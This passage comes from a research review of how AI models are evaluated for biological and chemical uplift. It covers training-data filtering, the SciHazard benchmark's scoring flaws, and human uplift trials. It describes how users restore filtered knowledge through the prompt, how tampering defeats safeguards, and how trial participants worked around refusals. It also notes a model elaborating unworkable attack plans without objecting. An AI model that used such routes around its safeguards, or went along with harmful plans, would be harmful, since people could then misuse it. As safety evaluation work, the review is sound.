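An ordinary model may answer a specialised question from memory, but with a filtered one the user has to supply the relevant text. The user therefore still does part of the assembly work, finding and selecting the sources, which could be a real obstacle for a novice who doesn't know which papers matter. Most of that obstacle disappears if the model can search the web and the papers are easy to find. O'Brien and colleagues add that the user could in that case have run the same search without the model, which is the substitution objection again.

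The method adds less than 1% to the computation used in training. In a check against labelled documents, the list of terms flagged 98% of those it was meant to catch, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. A narrower list would flag less ordinary science but miss more of the target documents.

Even a perfect filter on the training data does not guarantee what a model will output. Bogen and colleagues give the example of an image generator trained only on freely licensed pictures. Some of these were people's own holiday photographs with Mickey Mouse in them, so the model can still draw something very like him. A language model can similarly infer a missing fact from related ones. Bogen and colleagues also borrow the word "ununlearning" for when a user puts removed knowledge back through the prompt, which is what the open-book test measured.

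Filtering seems to work better on some kinds of content than others. Other teams have filtered toxic text out of training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke. O'Brien and colleagues think the results differ because specialised facts are precise and come from a few documents, whereas rudeness needs no particular facts. If they are right, filtering should work best on obscure technical details, which are also the details for which a long context window matters most. Removing them from a model's memory makes the user's own documents more important.

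The team also tried adding false biology to the training text, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. A safeguard called circuit breaking did better on the open-book test. It trains a model to become incoherent whenever the sensitive subject comes up, so the model fails even when it is given the answer. Filtering resisted tampering for much longer than the other safeguards, but no combination the team tested withstood all of it.

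The open-book result is more hopeful for models that a company runs on its own servers. The company could train the model without the sensitive literature and keep that literature in a separate library that only verified researchers could connect to the model. Judging by the near-baseline scores, those researchers would lose little, while everyone else would have a model that knows less. This wouldn't affect access to papers that anyone can download.

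### Grading a combination apart from its parts

A test with one helpful passage can't show what happens when the useful information is scattered. In *SciHazard*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tried to measure this directly. They used language models to generate 2,400 hazardous questions in 12 disciplines, from chemistry to law, and added 600 harmless questions with similar vocabulary to identify systems that refuse too readily. They then compared 31 systems: 19 ordinary chat models, nine deep research agents and three models specialised in science.

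Every answer gets two ratings from 1 to 4. One of them, executability, is close to what "actionable" means here. A judge model first uses a search to help it write a checklist of ten things a usable answer would contain, such as the necessary conditions, the steps and a way to confirm the result, and then checks the answer for each one. Some items are essential, and an answer that lacks any of these normally gets a low rating no matter how good the rest is.

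The other rating is for net-new risk. The judge picks out up to ten technical claims from the answer, searches the web and specialist databases for each one, and grades how easy it is to find. It separately grades how hard it would be to combine the scattered sources as the answer does, so an answer can get a high rating even when every claim in it is public.

Suppose someone used the same method to grade a plan for repairing an old harmonium. The plan gives the thickness of the replacement reeds, the right leather for the bellows and the highest humidity the instrument can tolerate. A search turns up each of these within a minute, but the reed thickness is in a French factory manual, the leather is in a shoemaker's handbook, and the humidity limit is in a museum's notes on a different instrument. Nobody searching for harmonium repairs would come across all three or know that they belong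 together. The grader would therefore give each claim a low mark for obscurity but give the combination a high mark for difficulty.

That second grade is a direct attempt to rate assembly effort, but a model estimated how hard the work would be on a three-level scale, and nobody timed a person doing it.

The judge model's ratings agree fairly well with those of experts. Three doctoral candidates rated answers to 173 of the questions, spending almost an hour and a half on each sample on average. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts agreed with one another at 0.82 on executability and 0.78 on net-new risk, but at only 0.57 when they gave a single mark for overall harm. The judge for the main results was Qwen3.5-35B, a mid-sized open model. Its ratings agreed with the experts' at 0.74 on both executability and net-new risk, which for net-new risk is nearly as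 high as the agreement among the experts.

The judging also responds to mistakes. When the team altered critical values in a set of answers so that the procedures would fail, the overall score fell by 27% with Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge. When Gemini instead gave each answer a single verdict, the score barely changed.

### How the formula treats refusals

Li and colleagues combine the ratings into one score:

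S = H × R × (E + N) / 8.

H is the severity of the question, from 1 to 5. R is 0 if the system refuses and 1 if it answers, E is executability and N is net-new risk. If a question has severity 4 and the answer gets 3 for executability and 2 for net-new risk, the score is

S = 4 × 1 × (3 + 2) / 8 = 2.5.

A refusal scores 0. The worst possible answer to the same question scores 4.

Because E and N can't go below 1, every answer scores at least a quarter of H. A system that answers every severity-4 question with useless, familiar information averages 1.0. A system that refuses 80% of those questions and gives the most dangerous possible answer to the rest averages 0.8, so the formula ranks it as safer. GPT-5.4 refused few questions, but its answers had the lowest ratings of any ordinary chat model, averaging 2.8 for E and N combined, where the minimum is 2. About 70% of its overall score therefore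 comes from the minimum that every answer receives.

Adding the two ratings also hides differences that matter for access. Perfect instructions that anyone could find in an encyclopedia (E = 4, N = 1) get the same total as a vaguer answer that connects facts nobody else has connected (E = 2, N = 3). N on its own is a better measure of what search and reading add.

### Why research agents scored higher

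The headline result of SciHazard is that deep research agents score 32.3% higher than ordinary chat models. The agents average 1.504 and the chat models 1.137. This looks like evidence that searching and reading make answers more dangerous, but two things determine the overall score:

overall score ≈ share of questions answered × average score per answer.

The o3 chat model answered 17.8% of the hazardous questions, with an average score of 3.372 per answer, so its overall score is about 0.178 × 3.372 = 0.60. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research answered 55%, with an average score of 2.931, so its overall score is about 0.55 × 2.931 = 1.61. Li and colleagues report a rise of 168%. Fewer refusals account for all of the rise, since the share answered roughly tripled while the score per answer fell by 13%.

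The 32.3% figure also comes from comparing different sets of models, since the team built agents on only some of the chat models. Eight agents have a chat counterpart in the results. Two are commercial products, and the other six run one of three models inside DeerFlow or WebThinker, two open programs that turn a chat model into a research agent.

| Chat model and agent | Score per answer: chat, agent | Net-new risk per answer: chat, agent |
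|---|---|---|
| o3, o3 Deep Research | 3.372, 2.931 | 2.054, 1.923 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini Deep Research | 2.329, 3.010 | 1.655, 2.032 |
| DeepSeek-R1, in DeerFlow | 2.895, 2.191 | 1.871, 1.657 |
| DeepSeek-R1, in WebThinker | 2.895, 2.869 | 1.871, 1.986 |
| o3-mini, in DeerFlow | 2.694, 2.372 | 1.896, 1.741 |
| o3-mini, in WebThinker | 2.694, 2.384 | 1.896, 1.800 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, in DeerFlow | 2.798, 1.427 | 1.950, 1.211 |
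| Qwen3.5-35B, in WebThinker | 2.798, 2.769 | 1.950, 1.990 |

Across these eight pairings, the overall score rose by an average of 62%, about twice the headline figure. The agents scored higher because they answered more of the questions, about 58% compared with 35% for the chat models. The score per answer rose in only one pairing. Net-new risk per answer rose in three, but its average across all eight fell from 1.89 to 1.79.

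A fall in refusals still increases access, because a person who gets an answer is better off than one who doesn't. But it is a different problem from the one posed by long-context reading. A developer can train an agent to refuse what the chat model refuses, which would close the gap without changing how well the agent reads. Refusal also varies so much that it can hide other differences in a combined score. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that the behaviour of 52 models spanned more than 90 percentage points on prompts that models ought to decline.

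### How far to trust the figures

Gemini Deep Research is the only agent whose answers scored higher than its chat counterpart's, and Li and colleagues take this as a sign that retrieval supplies hazardous knowledge the model lacks. But the agent's published figures are inconsistent. The table gives a refusal rate of 63.1%, so it answered 36.9% of the questions. Multiplying that share by its average score per answer, 3.010, gives an overall score of 1.11, but the published score is 1.856. For every other system, the same calculation comes within about 2.5% of the published score. The team may have entered the share answered as the refusal rate, since 0.631 × 3.010 is 1.90. If Gemini's overall score were 1.11 instead, the agents' lead over the chat models would shrink from 32.3% to 25%.

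A broader problem is that most of the published scores are higher than the formula allows. H can't exceed 5, so the average score per answer can't exceed five eighths of the sum of the average E and the average N. For o3 this ceiling is 3.305, but the published score is 3.372. Of the 31 systems, 28 are above their ceilings, mostly by a few percent, though Gemini Deep Research is 9% above. They should be well below, because the team describes its questions as spread over all five levels of severity. Perhaps the averages cover different sets of answers, or the team scaled the scores in some way that the formula doesn't include. Comparisons between systems may still be valid if the same thing happened to all of them. The net-new ratings aren't calculated with the formula, which is another reason to prefer them.

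Most of the differences in net-new risk are small, and the team may have measured them on few answers. To the precision given, seven of the nine agents have refusal rates on the hazardous questions that are multiples of 1/120, and all nine have refusal rates on the harmless questions that are multiples of 1/60. This suggests that the team ran most of the agents on about 120 hazardous questions rather than 2,400. An agent that answered 55% of those would have given 66 answers. If individual ratings typically differ from the average by 0.8, chance alone could move an average over 66 answers by about 0.2 in either direction. The rise for Gemini Deep Research is larger than that, but the other two rises, of 0.12 and 0.04, and most of the falls are not. Qwen3.5-35B in DeerFlow had the largest fall, but it was probably malfunctioning, since it refused 88% of the harmless questions and 53% of the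 hazardous ones.

The chat models and the agents also answered different questions, so their averages per answer are hard to compare. If o3 Deep Research answered every question that o3 answered, and did so exactly as dangerously, its additional answers would need to average about 2.7 to produce the published figure of 2.931. That is quite plausible if the additional answers were vaguer or dealt with milder questions. The average could therefore be lower even if scores on the questions both systems answered stayed the same or rose. Testing this would require comparing the two systems' answers to the same questions.

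The net-new risk rating may make agents look less risky relative to chat models. The judge searches the web for each claim, and it can usually find a claim that an agent took from a web page. A chat model without search sometimes invents a detail, and when the judge's search finds nothing, the judge might grade the invention as rare knowledge. If this happens often, the chat models' net-new ratings are too high and could hide a real gain from reading. Invented details should still lower the executability rating.

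The judge is always a language model, and the one used for the main results is also one of the models tested, both alone and inside two of the agents. Its agreement with the experts gives some confidence in its grading of ordinary answers, but less in its grading of unusual ones, where a model of moderate ability has to recognise that a combination of facts is both new and correct.

SciHazard doesn't isolate the effect of reading many documents either. The agents chose their own sources from the live web, so the comparison can't separate an answer based on three pages from one based on 300. The commercial agents may also differ from the chat models in their training as well as their tools. The six pairings built on DeerFlow and WebThinker are cleaner because the underlying model stays the same. The choice of program seems to matter in these pairings, since net-new risk fell in all three with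 DeerFlow but rose in two with WebThinker and fell in the third. How an agent organises its reading may matter more than whether it can search.

The average net-new rating, on a scale of 1 to 4, was about 2 or lower for nearly every system, with or without search. The judge therefore saw most answers as adding fairly little to what a reader could find and put together. But averages are a poor guide to danger. A system would average 2 if every answer rated 2, or if two thirds rated 1 and a third rated 4, and the second case would be far more worrying.

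## Trials in which people answer and plan with a model's help

SciHazard used a language model to rate the answers, and no person had to use them. In uplift trials, researchers usually give one group of people a model and the internet and another group only the internet, set both groups the same questions or planning task, and compare the graded results. Nobody does laboratory work in these trials, so they cover the effort of assembling information but not of acting on it.

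### The trials of 2023 and 2024

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published one of the first trials in January 2024. Teams acting as attackers planned a biological attack, some using only the internet and others using a language model as well. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), RAND randomly assigned 15 teams and found no significant difference in viability between the plans made with and without a model (p = 0.64). If the models made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 64% of the time. Peppin and colleagues report that the trial had 45 participants, with varied experience of biology and language models.

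Because people worked in teams, RAND's trial produced 15 scores rather than 45. Even with an equal split, 15 teams can reliably detect only a difference of at least about one and a half times the typical spread between teams, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The models were public versions from summer 2023 that refused some requests. The result therefore reflects their safeguards as well as their abilities, and the refused requests provide no evidence of how well the models could have read the material.

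OpenAI's trial, also from January 2024, had 50 participants with doctorates in biology and 50 students. It used a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards, which avoided much of the refusal problem. On a ten-point scale, the model raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and their completeness by 0.82. For students, the gains were 0.25 and 0.41. None of these gains was statistically significant. But if individual scores typically differed from the average by two points, a gap between two groups of 25 would have to reach about 1.1 points to be significant, so the experts' gain may well have been real. GPT-4 had no browsing or other tools, so its answers drew only on its training and on what participants typed or pasted in.

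Meta's trial of Llama 3 tested much more directly whether a model helps people use a body of literature. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six-hour sessions in which pairs of people wrote fictitious plans for a biological or chemical attack. Some pairs had no formal training, and others had some training and practical experience. The control pairs had only the internet. The remaining pairs also had Llama 3, which could search the web, read PDFs, run code, and draw on hundreds of relevant scientific papers that Meta had found by keyword search and loaded in advance. Meta found no significant uplift from using Llama 3.

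Meta's trial is the only one of these in which the experimenters supplied a large collection, but its result is weak evidence about current models. Two people can't read hundreds of papers in six hours, so a model that could process the papers for them should have given them an advantage. Llama 3, however, is an old model whose window of 128,000 tokens holds only about a dozen papers, and it was given retrieved passages. A positive result would also have been hard to interpret. The control pairs could look for the same papers online but didn't have the collection, so a gain could have come from the model, its search tools or Meta's choice of papers.

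### Novices with the models of 2025

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more detailed trial. The team came mostly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. The 57 participants were novices in biology. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, and spent two months on six sets of written questions, alternating between tasks with and without models. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most did one long task, either with or without models.

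The group with models could use several at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and could ask Gemini Deep Research for one report an hour. The control group had ordinary web search, with Google's AI summaries hidden. Time limits ran from an hour and a half for most written questions to 13 hours for the longest task.

Across all the tasks, models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The team's summary calls novices with models "4.16 times more accurate", with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high. The odds of a correct answer at 5% accuracy are 0.05 / 0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying them by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of 18%.

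| Task set | Internet only | With models | Experts, internet only | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2% | – | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8% | – | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) |
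| One of three coding tasks | 16.7% | 77.8% | – | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | – | – |

A dash marks a score that the team didn't collect or reported only in a chart. World Class Biology, the eighth set, is missing for the same reason.

Some of the low scores reflect strict marking. In three of the sets, a person had to pick out every true statement in a list, and one mistake made the whole answer wrong. Random guessing on a list of four statements succeeds about 6% of the time. The control group therefore did about as well on the virology test as random guessing would on the shortest lists, despite having up to 90 minutes per question. The novices with models were still ahead when the team gave partial credit.

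Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. The experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices could take up to an hour and a half. The result is impressive, but less so than the scores alone suggest, because it is evidence that a novice with a model and plenty of time can match a specialist working quickly without one.

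A bigger weakness is that all the results on the written sets come from ten people, so their 400 or so answers are much better evidence about those ten than about novices in general. Some had tested language models before and may have been unusually good at using them. Models helped on seven of the eight sets, so the direction of the result is hard to doubt, but the size could be quite different in another group.

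The participants were also poor judges of their own answers. When novices with models said they were 100% confident, their accuracy averaged about 45%, compared with about 35% for the control group. Models made people more confident at every stage of the work, and their confidence tracked accuracy somewhat better than the control group's. In real use, nobody would have marked their plans to show them their mistakes.

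### Why people did worse than the model alone

On most of the question sets with figures, the best model alone outscored novices who could consult several models. The gap was largest in molecular biology, where a model alone scored 49.2% and the novices 25.3%. Many novices would have scored higher if they had pasted each question into a model and copied the answer.

If distrust alone explained the fall from 49.2% to 25.3%, the novices would have had to discard about 54% of the model's answers. This crude estimate assumes that they discarded right and wrong answers equally often, and that they were right only 5% of the time when they discarded the model's answer. Zhang and colleagues found signs of distrust. People tried to verify what a model told them in 83% of cases, and in 52% they were unsure when comparing the answers of different models. People who deferred more to the models tended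 to score higher.

Distrust probably explains only part of the gap, some of which comes from differences in method. The team could identify the best model after seeing the scores, but the participants had to choose without them. The participants may also have asked vague questions or stopped too early, whereas the models working alone received the complete question in a format designed for testing.

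Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions in many subjects, was the clearest exception. Novices with models scored 27.8%, and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model helps on open-ended questions. However, the seven-point lead is weak evidence. The set had only 18 questions with one participant for each, and the team stopped collecting data early because a few participants had found some of the questions online.

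If users are the bottleneck, a trial with people understates what they could get from the same model by using it more skillfully, or from an agent that does the whole task without asking them to choose. A novice's results could then improve even if models stopped improving. But the models tested alone also had expert help, because a specialist wrote every question, and someone with a vague aim wouldn't have such a question to enter.

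### Developers' trials with biologists

Few developers publish trials of this kind. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies in July 2025 and listed a trial only for Anthropic, omitting older trials by OpenAI and Meta. In the Anthropic trial, groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either "basic internet resources" alone or those resources and Claude. The consultancy Deloitte graded the results. Deloitte had bought Gryphon Scientific, which Peppin and colleagues list in connection with the RAND trial, the OpenAI trial and an earlier Anthropic trial. The same few specialists have therefore handled much of this evidence.

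Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher than the control group and made substantially fewer critical errors. Anthropic contrasts this with the result of RAND's similarly designed trial and attributes the difference to better models. That seems likely, but Anthropic also removed Claude's safeguards for its trial, while RAND's teams had to work around refusals.

Anthropic has since moved to harder tasks and better-trained people. In its 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virology procedure whose method was already published. Graders marked each protocol out of 96 points and checked it for 18 critical errors, any of which would make the procedure fail.

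| Group | Size | Average critical errors out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The control group for the two newer models had only six people. Anthropic reports that the biologists who used Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than this group, but none of the protocols was complete. The best one had two critical errors, as did the best one written with Opus 4.6.

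Sources give different control scores for the trial. Secondary accounts report averages of 0.64 with Mythos Preview and 0.37 with only the internet, presumably as shares of the 96 points. *Section 2*, a summary of the same report, gives 0.27 for a control group and 0.68 for the model working alone. The two control figures may belong to different groups, because Anthropic's chart includes a second control group of 11 people from the earlier Opus 4.5 trial. By either figure, the biologists with Mythos Preview scored well above those without it.

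A protocol can score higher and still be far from workable. An average of 4.3 errors in 18 critical points means that the biologists got each point right about 76% of the time. If errors were independent, less than 1% of protocols (0.76^18) would have none. Anthropic had set an average below 1.8 errors as its threshold for a notable result, and at that level about 15% of protocols would have no critical errors. The average would have to fall to about 0.7 for half of them to have none. Real errors tend to cluster, so more protocols might be error-free than these figures imply. Anthropic also stresses that experts would find it difficult to carry out even a perfect protocol.

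The model alone did slightly better than the average biologist using it. Its five protocols ranked between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the biologists' protocols, and each had three to five critical errors. This fits the novices' results but is more surprising, because people with doctorates in biology should be able to catch some of a model's mistakes. With 12 biologists and five model runs, though, the safest conclusion is that the biologists added little that the graders could detect.

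Anthropic ran a second trial in which ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological event, again with up to 16 hours. Graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They noticed that when a participant started from an unworkable idea, the model sometimes elaborated on it without objecting. Even a model that reads very well could do this by collecting good sources for a bad plan, and the number of sources might reassure the user.

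Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 as successors to Mythos Preview. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Such judgments still rely heavily on human trials and expert testing. In an independent review of the evidence on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR found that Anthropic's risk assessment depended mostly on the model's failures in exercises with experts and non-experts.

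Another recent developer report, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), includes a human trial and concludes that the Beam model adds an "immaterial" amount of biological capability compared with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Comparing Beam with other models is a sensible way to decide whether one more release matters, but it can't show how much easier models in general have made the work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* instead defines uplift relative to search engines, open literature and community forums.

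The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in December 2025 that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for a virology task with a model as with only the internet. Both this result and Anthropic's show that models now help people write better protocols. They differ on whether those protocols are good enough to use, probably because "feasible" is a lower standard than passing all 18 of Anthropic's checks.

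### How much of the gain came from reading documents

In most of these trials, participants with models could in principle give them papers or web pages to read. But the experimenters compared models to the internet and didn't try to isolate the effect of the models reading documents.

| Trial | Documents available to the model | Control group's literature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, models of 2023 | No supplied collection | Internet | No significant gain |
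| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Only what people typed or pasted in | Internet | No significant gain |
| Meta, Llama 3 | Hundreds of supplied papers, PDFs, web search | Internet, without the collection | No significant gain |
| Novices, eight task sets | Web pages through Deep Research, once an hour | Web search, and the key paper for one set | Accuracy up from 5% to 17% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 planning | No supplied collection | Basic internet resources | Much higher scores |
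| Anthropic, Mythos Preview protocol | Search and research tools | Internet | Higher scores, no complete protocol |

All the control groups could reach the open literature, at least in principle, though they did not necessarily have any given paper in hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a report on a laboratory trial, describes this access more clearly than most. Its control group could use preprint servers, public databases and online textbooks, while firewalls blocked AI tools.

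We know much less about what people did with these tools. In the novice trial, participants handed in their Deep Research reports, but the main results don't separate answers written with those reports from the rest. The answers mention an average of 1.1 sources with models and 0.65 without. Participants may have consulted more sources than they mentioned, but nothing suggests that any of them were distilling dozens of papers. In its account of the protocol trial, Anthropic doesn't say whether the biologists uploaded papers or how often they used the search tools.

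The strongest evidence on the source of the gain is how models performed alone. In the novice trial, they answered most of the written sets from a single prompt, apparently without searching. On questions about human pathogens, they averaged 41.1%. Novices with models, web search and Deep Research scored 41.3%, and novices with only the internet scored 10.4%. What the models learned in training could therefore account for the whole difference between the two groups of novices. Reading may still have helped on some questions, with bad choices by the novices cancelling the benefit, but the scores can be explained without assuming this.

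Long-Form Virology, the only set on which models didn't help, supports the same conclusion. It was a design task of up to 13 hours, and every participant received the published paper it was based on. The control group scored 58.2% and the group with models 53.4%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Zhang and colleagues think the models had less to add because participants had to read literature rather than search for it. If so, models helped on the other sets by supplying or finding the right information, and a novice given the right paper could read it well enough without help.

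This explanation is attractive, but only 15 people did the task, the team accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help. The participants' background can't be the whole explanation, since people from the same technical group gained a great deal from models in one of the coding tasks. The task also came with one text that everyone knew was relevant, as in the open-book test of the filtered models, so a model might still help more with 40 conflicting papers.

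Models can also teach people by explaining concepts, which 35% of participants in the novice trial chose as the most useful kind of help, while 25% chose finding information. The scores of participants with models rose over the course of many tasks, while the control group's hardly changed. This could reflect gradual learning, or people slowly working out what to ask. Zhang and colleagues suggest that correcting major errors explains more of the improvement than gathering information does. They estimate that models raised the frequency of such corrections by 37 percentage points, with an interval from 6 to 67.

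That estimate is shaky. A language model classified the participants' notes, and it recorded a major correction at any point in only 17% of the cases with models, which is hard to reconcile with a rise of 37 points. It also recorded refusals by a language model in 22% of the control cases, although the control group wasn't allowed to use one. The results are reported as percentages "of participants", but those for the group with models are all multiples of 1/77 and the whole trial had only 57 people, so the team probably counted some people once for each task set. The widely quoted finding that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty with safeguards therefore seems to mean that the notes mentioned no such difficulty in 69 of 77 cases.

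A rough comparison between two of Anthropic's trials shows no sign that a longer window improved the biologists' protocols. Opus 4.6 brought a million-token window to Anthropic's main line of models and was much better than earlier Claude models at finding facts in very long inputs. If long reading were what held the biologists back, those with Opus 4.6 should have done better than those with Opus 4.5, but they made more critical errors, 6.6 on average against 5.6. The groups had ten people each, and the Opus 4.5 group had four days for its 16 hours of work instead of three, so the difference may be noise. It is also unclear how much of the window the biologists used.

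Trained knowledge therefore explains most of what the novices gained on written questions. How much it contributes to planning and protocol writing is unknown, because a model with search tools combines memory, reading and explanation. Experts who tested Mythos Preview said it compressed weeks of reading across several fields into one session, but this was an impression, and nobody timed them. Most of the trials also used models released before any could reliably read a million tokens. The novices of 2025 had no model comparable to GPT-6 Astra, and none of these trials measured what happens when a person gives a current model 40 well-chosen papers.

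## Trials in which novices do the laboratory work

The largest study of whether language models help novices carry out laboratory protocols is a randomised trial that Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran from June to August 2025 and reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The researchers gave 153 novices access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. About half of the novices had language models and the internet, and the rest had only the internet.

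### Five tasks and no instructions

Participants had at most two weeks of practice in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half were in biological fields, so they probably knew more biology than the average member of the public. Everyone took a safety course and four hours of training in using language models before the researchers randomly assigned them to groups.

After that, they received goals but no procedures, so they had to find or devise a method and pick the materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked, using harmless materials. The tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid (a warm-up), growing cells, joining pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring a quantity of RNA. The middle three formed the "core sequence", which stands in for the laboratory work of making a virus.

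The model group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, with the safety classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests) switched off. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Five of the 76 people in the internet group and four of the 77 in the model group completed the core sequence. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a shorter account for general readers, gives the success rates for each task.

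| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 1.25 |
| Joining DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 |
| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 |
| Core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 |

The bottom row is the trial's preregistered main result, and it is very imprecise. If one more person with models had finished and one fewer without, the model group would have been ahead. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a large handicap to a large benefit. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the model group and 12% of the internet group to succeed. Because completion rates were so low, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

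### What the pooled estimate means

The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model, in which the chance of success depends on the difficulty of the task, the participant's general skill and whether the participant had language models. They also assumed that the benefit of language models is related across tasks, so results from the other tasks help to estimate the benefit on a task with few successes.

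They then used it to predict the benefit on a similar task that nobody in the trial had attempted. They estimated that novices with language models would be 1.42 times as likely to succeed, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of people complete a task with the internet alone, about 28% would complete it with models, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 52%. They estimated an 85.5% probability that models help at all.

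This is the best single summary of the trial, but the team chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The higher figure also depends somewhat on the assumptions, since the plain average of the five observed ratios is about 1.25. I read the result as evidence of a modest benefit from mid-2025 models and fairly good evidence against a very large one.

### Faster work and more progress on the way

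The clearest benefit was in growing cells. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), but it was larger and significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, where 80% of the model group succeeded, compared with 63% of the other group. The model group also made a median of three attempts, compared with four. Counting people who never succeeded as taking the full 53 days, the model group took 33 days on average and the other group took 39. This 1.2-fold saving is modest, as expected when practice takes up much of the time. People worked on several tasks at once, so these times reflect how efficiently they worked overall rather than how long they spent on the cells alone.

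The researchers also split the four main tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The model group was ahead on 21 of them. In Active Site's shorter account, the figure is 16 of 17. These counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so an early lead carries into later steps. In a separate analysis of how far each person got, the estimated probability that models helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

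Joining DNA was the exception at the last step. In the model group, 22 people made at least one of the two required products well enough to pass an intermediate check, compared with 18 in the internet group. But only 12 of those 22 went on to make both products perfectly, compared with 14 of the 18 in the internet group. With numbers this small, the reversal may be due to chance.

### Why both groups preferred video

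In exit surveys, both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. The researchers suggest that demonstrations teach some skills better than text does, such as keeping a sample free of contamination or recognising healthy cells by eye. These skills are standard examples of tacit knowledge, but video can apparently teach some of them. More than half of the internet group grew cells successfully without a teacher, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such skills require personal instruction.

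The survey may understate how helpful participants found the models, because those who found them helpful may have split their votes among products from three companies. The model group also used language models more than any single website. But its members became less convinced that the models were helping between the second week and the eighth, while people in the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped them.

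A model that had read every relevant paper still couldn't give people the help they got from the videos, unless it could also find the right video or describe the movements well. Long-context reading therefore seems least useful for the tasks people most wanted to see demonstrated.

### Recounting the failures

Many people took the trial as evidence that practical skill was the main barrier, and the original figures for the DNA task seemed to support this. Of the 77 people in the model group, 60 asked for materials and 56 of those appeared to have asked for the right ones, but only 12 succeeded. So 44 people seemed to have known what to do but failed to do it.

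In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Their paper, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reports that many of the 56 had asked for several components, only some of which were right. The original scoring gave them credit anyway. The new count is based on what each person used in their last attempt.

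| Model group, DNA task | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right components | 56 | 33 |
| Also used the right method | – | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate at the hands-on step | 21% | 41% |

The recount leaves the number of successes unchanged but classifies the failures differently. Of the 48 people who asked for materials and failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked and 17 had a workable one. In the original count, those figures were 4 and 44. The larger obstacle for the model group on this task was therefore a wrong plan, an error made in the desk work of choosing components and a method.

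Practical skill still mattered, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed. Some of them may have made other planning mistakes, so the 17 failures may not all be due to a lack of manual skill. The recount also covers only one of the three core tasks and doesn't explain why so few people produced the virus.

### How far the recount can go

Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the success rate at the hands-on step "could be as high as 41%". The 31 people with a wrong plan might have failed that step even with the right one. If they had all had the right plan and succeeded at the same rate as the others, the model group would have had about 25 successes instead of 12, or 32% of the group.

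Even with the right plan, the 31 would probably have done worse than the people who planned correctly, because people who work out the right plan are probably more able or more careful in other ways too. In the trial, participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning had nearly twice the odds of growing cells successfully. At least nine people across both groups managed both to join DNA and to produce the virus, when only about four would have if success at the two tasks had been unrelated. If the 31 had been half as likely to succeed as the people who planned correctly, giving everyone a right plan would have produced about 18 successes, or 24% of the group.

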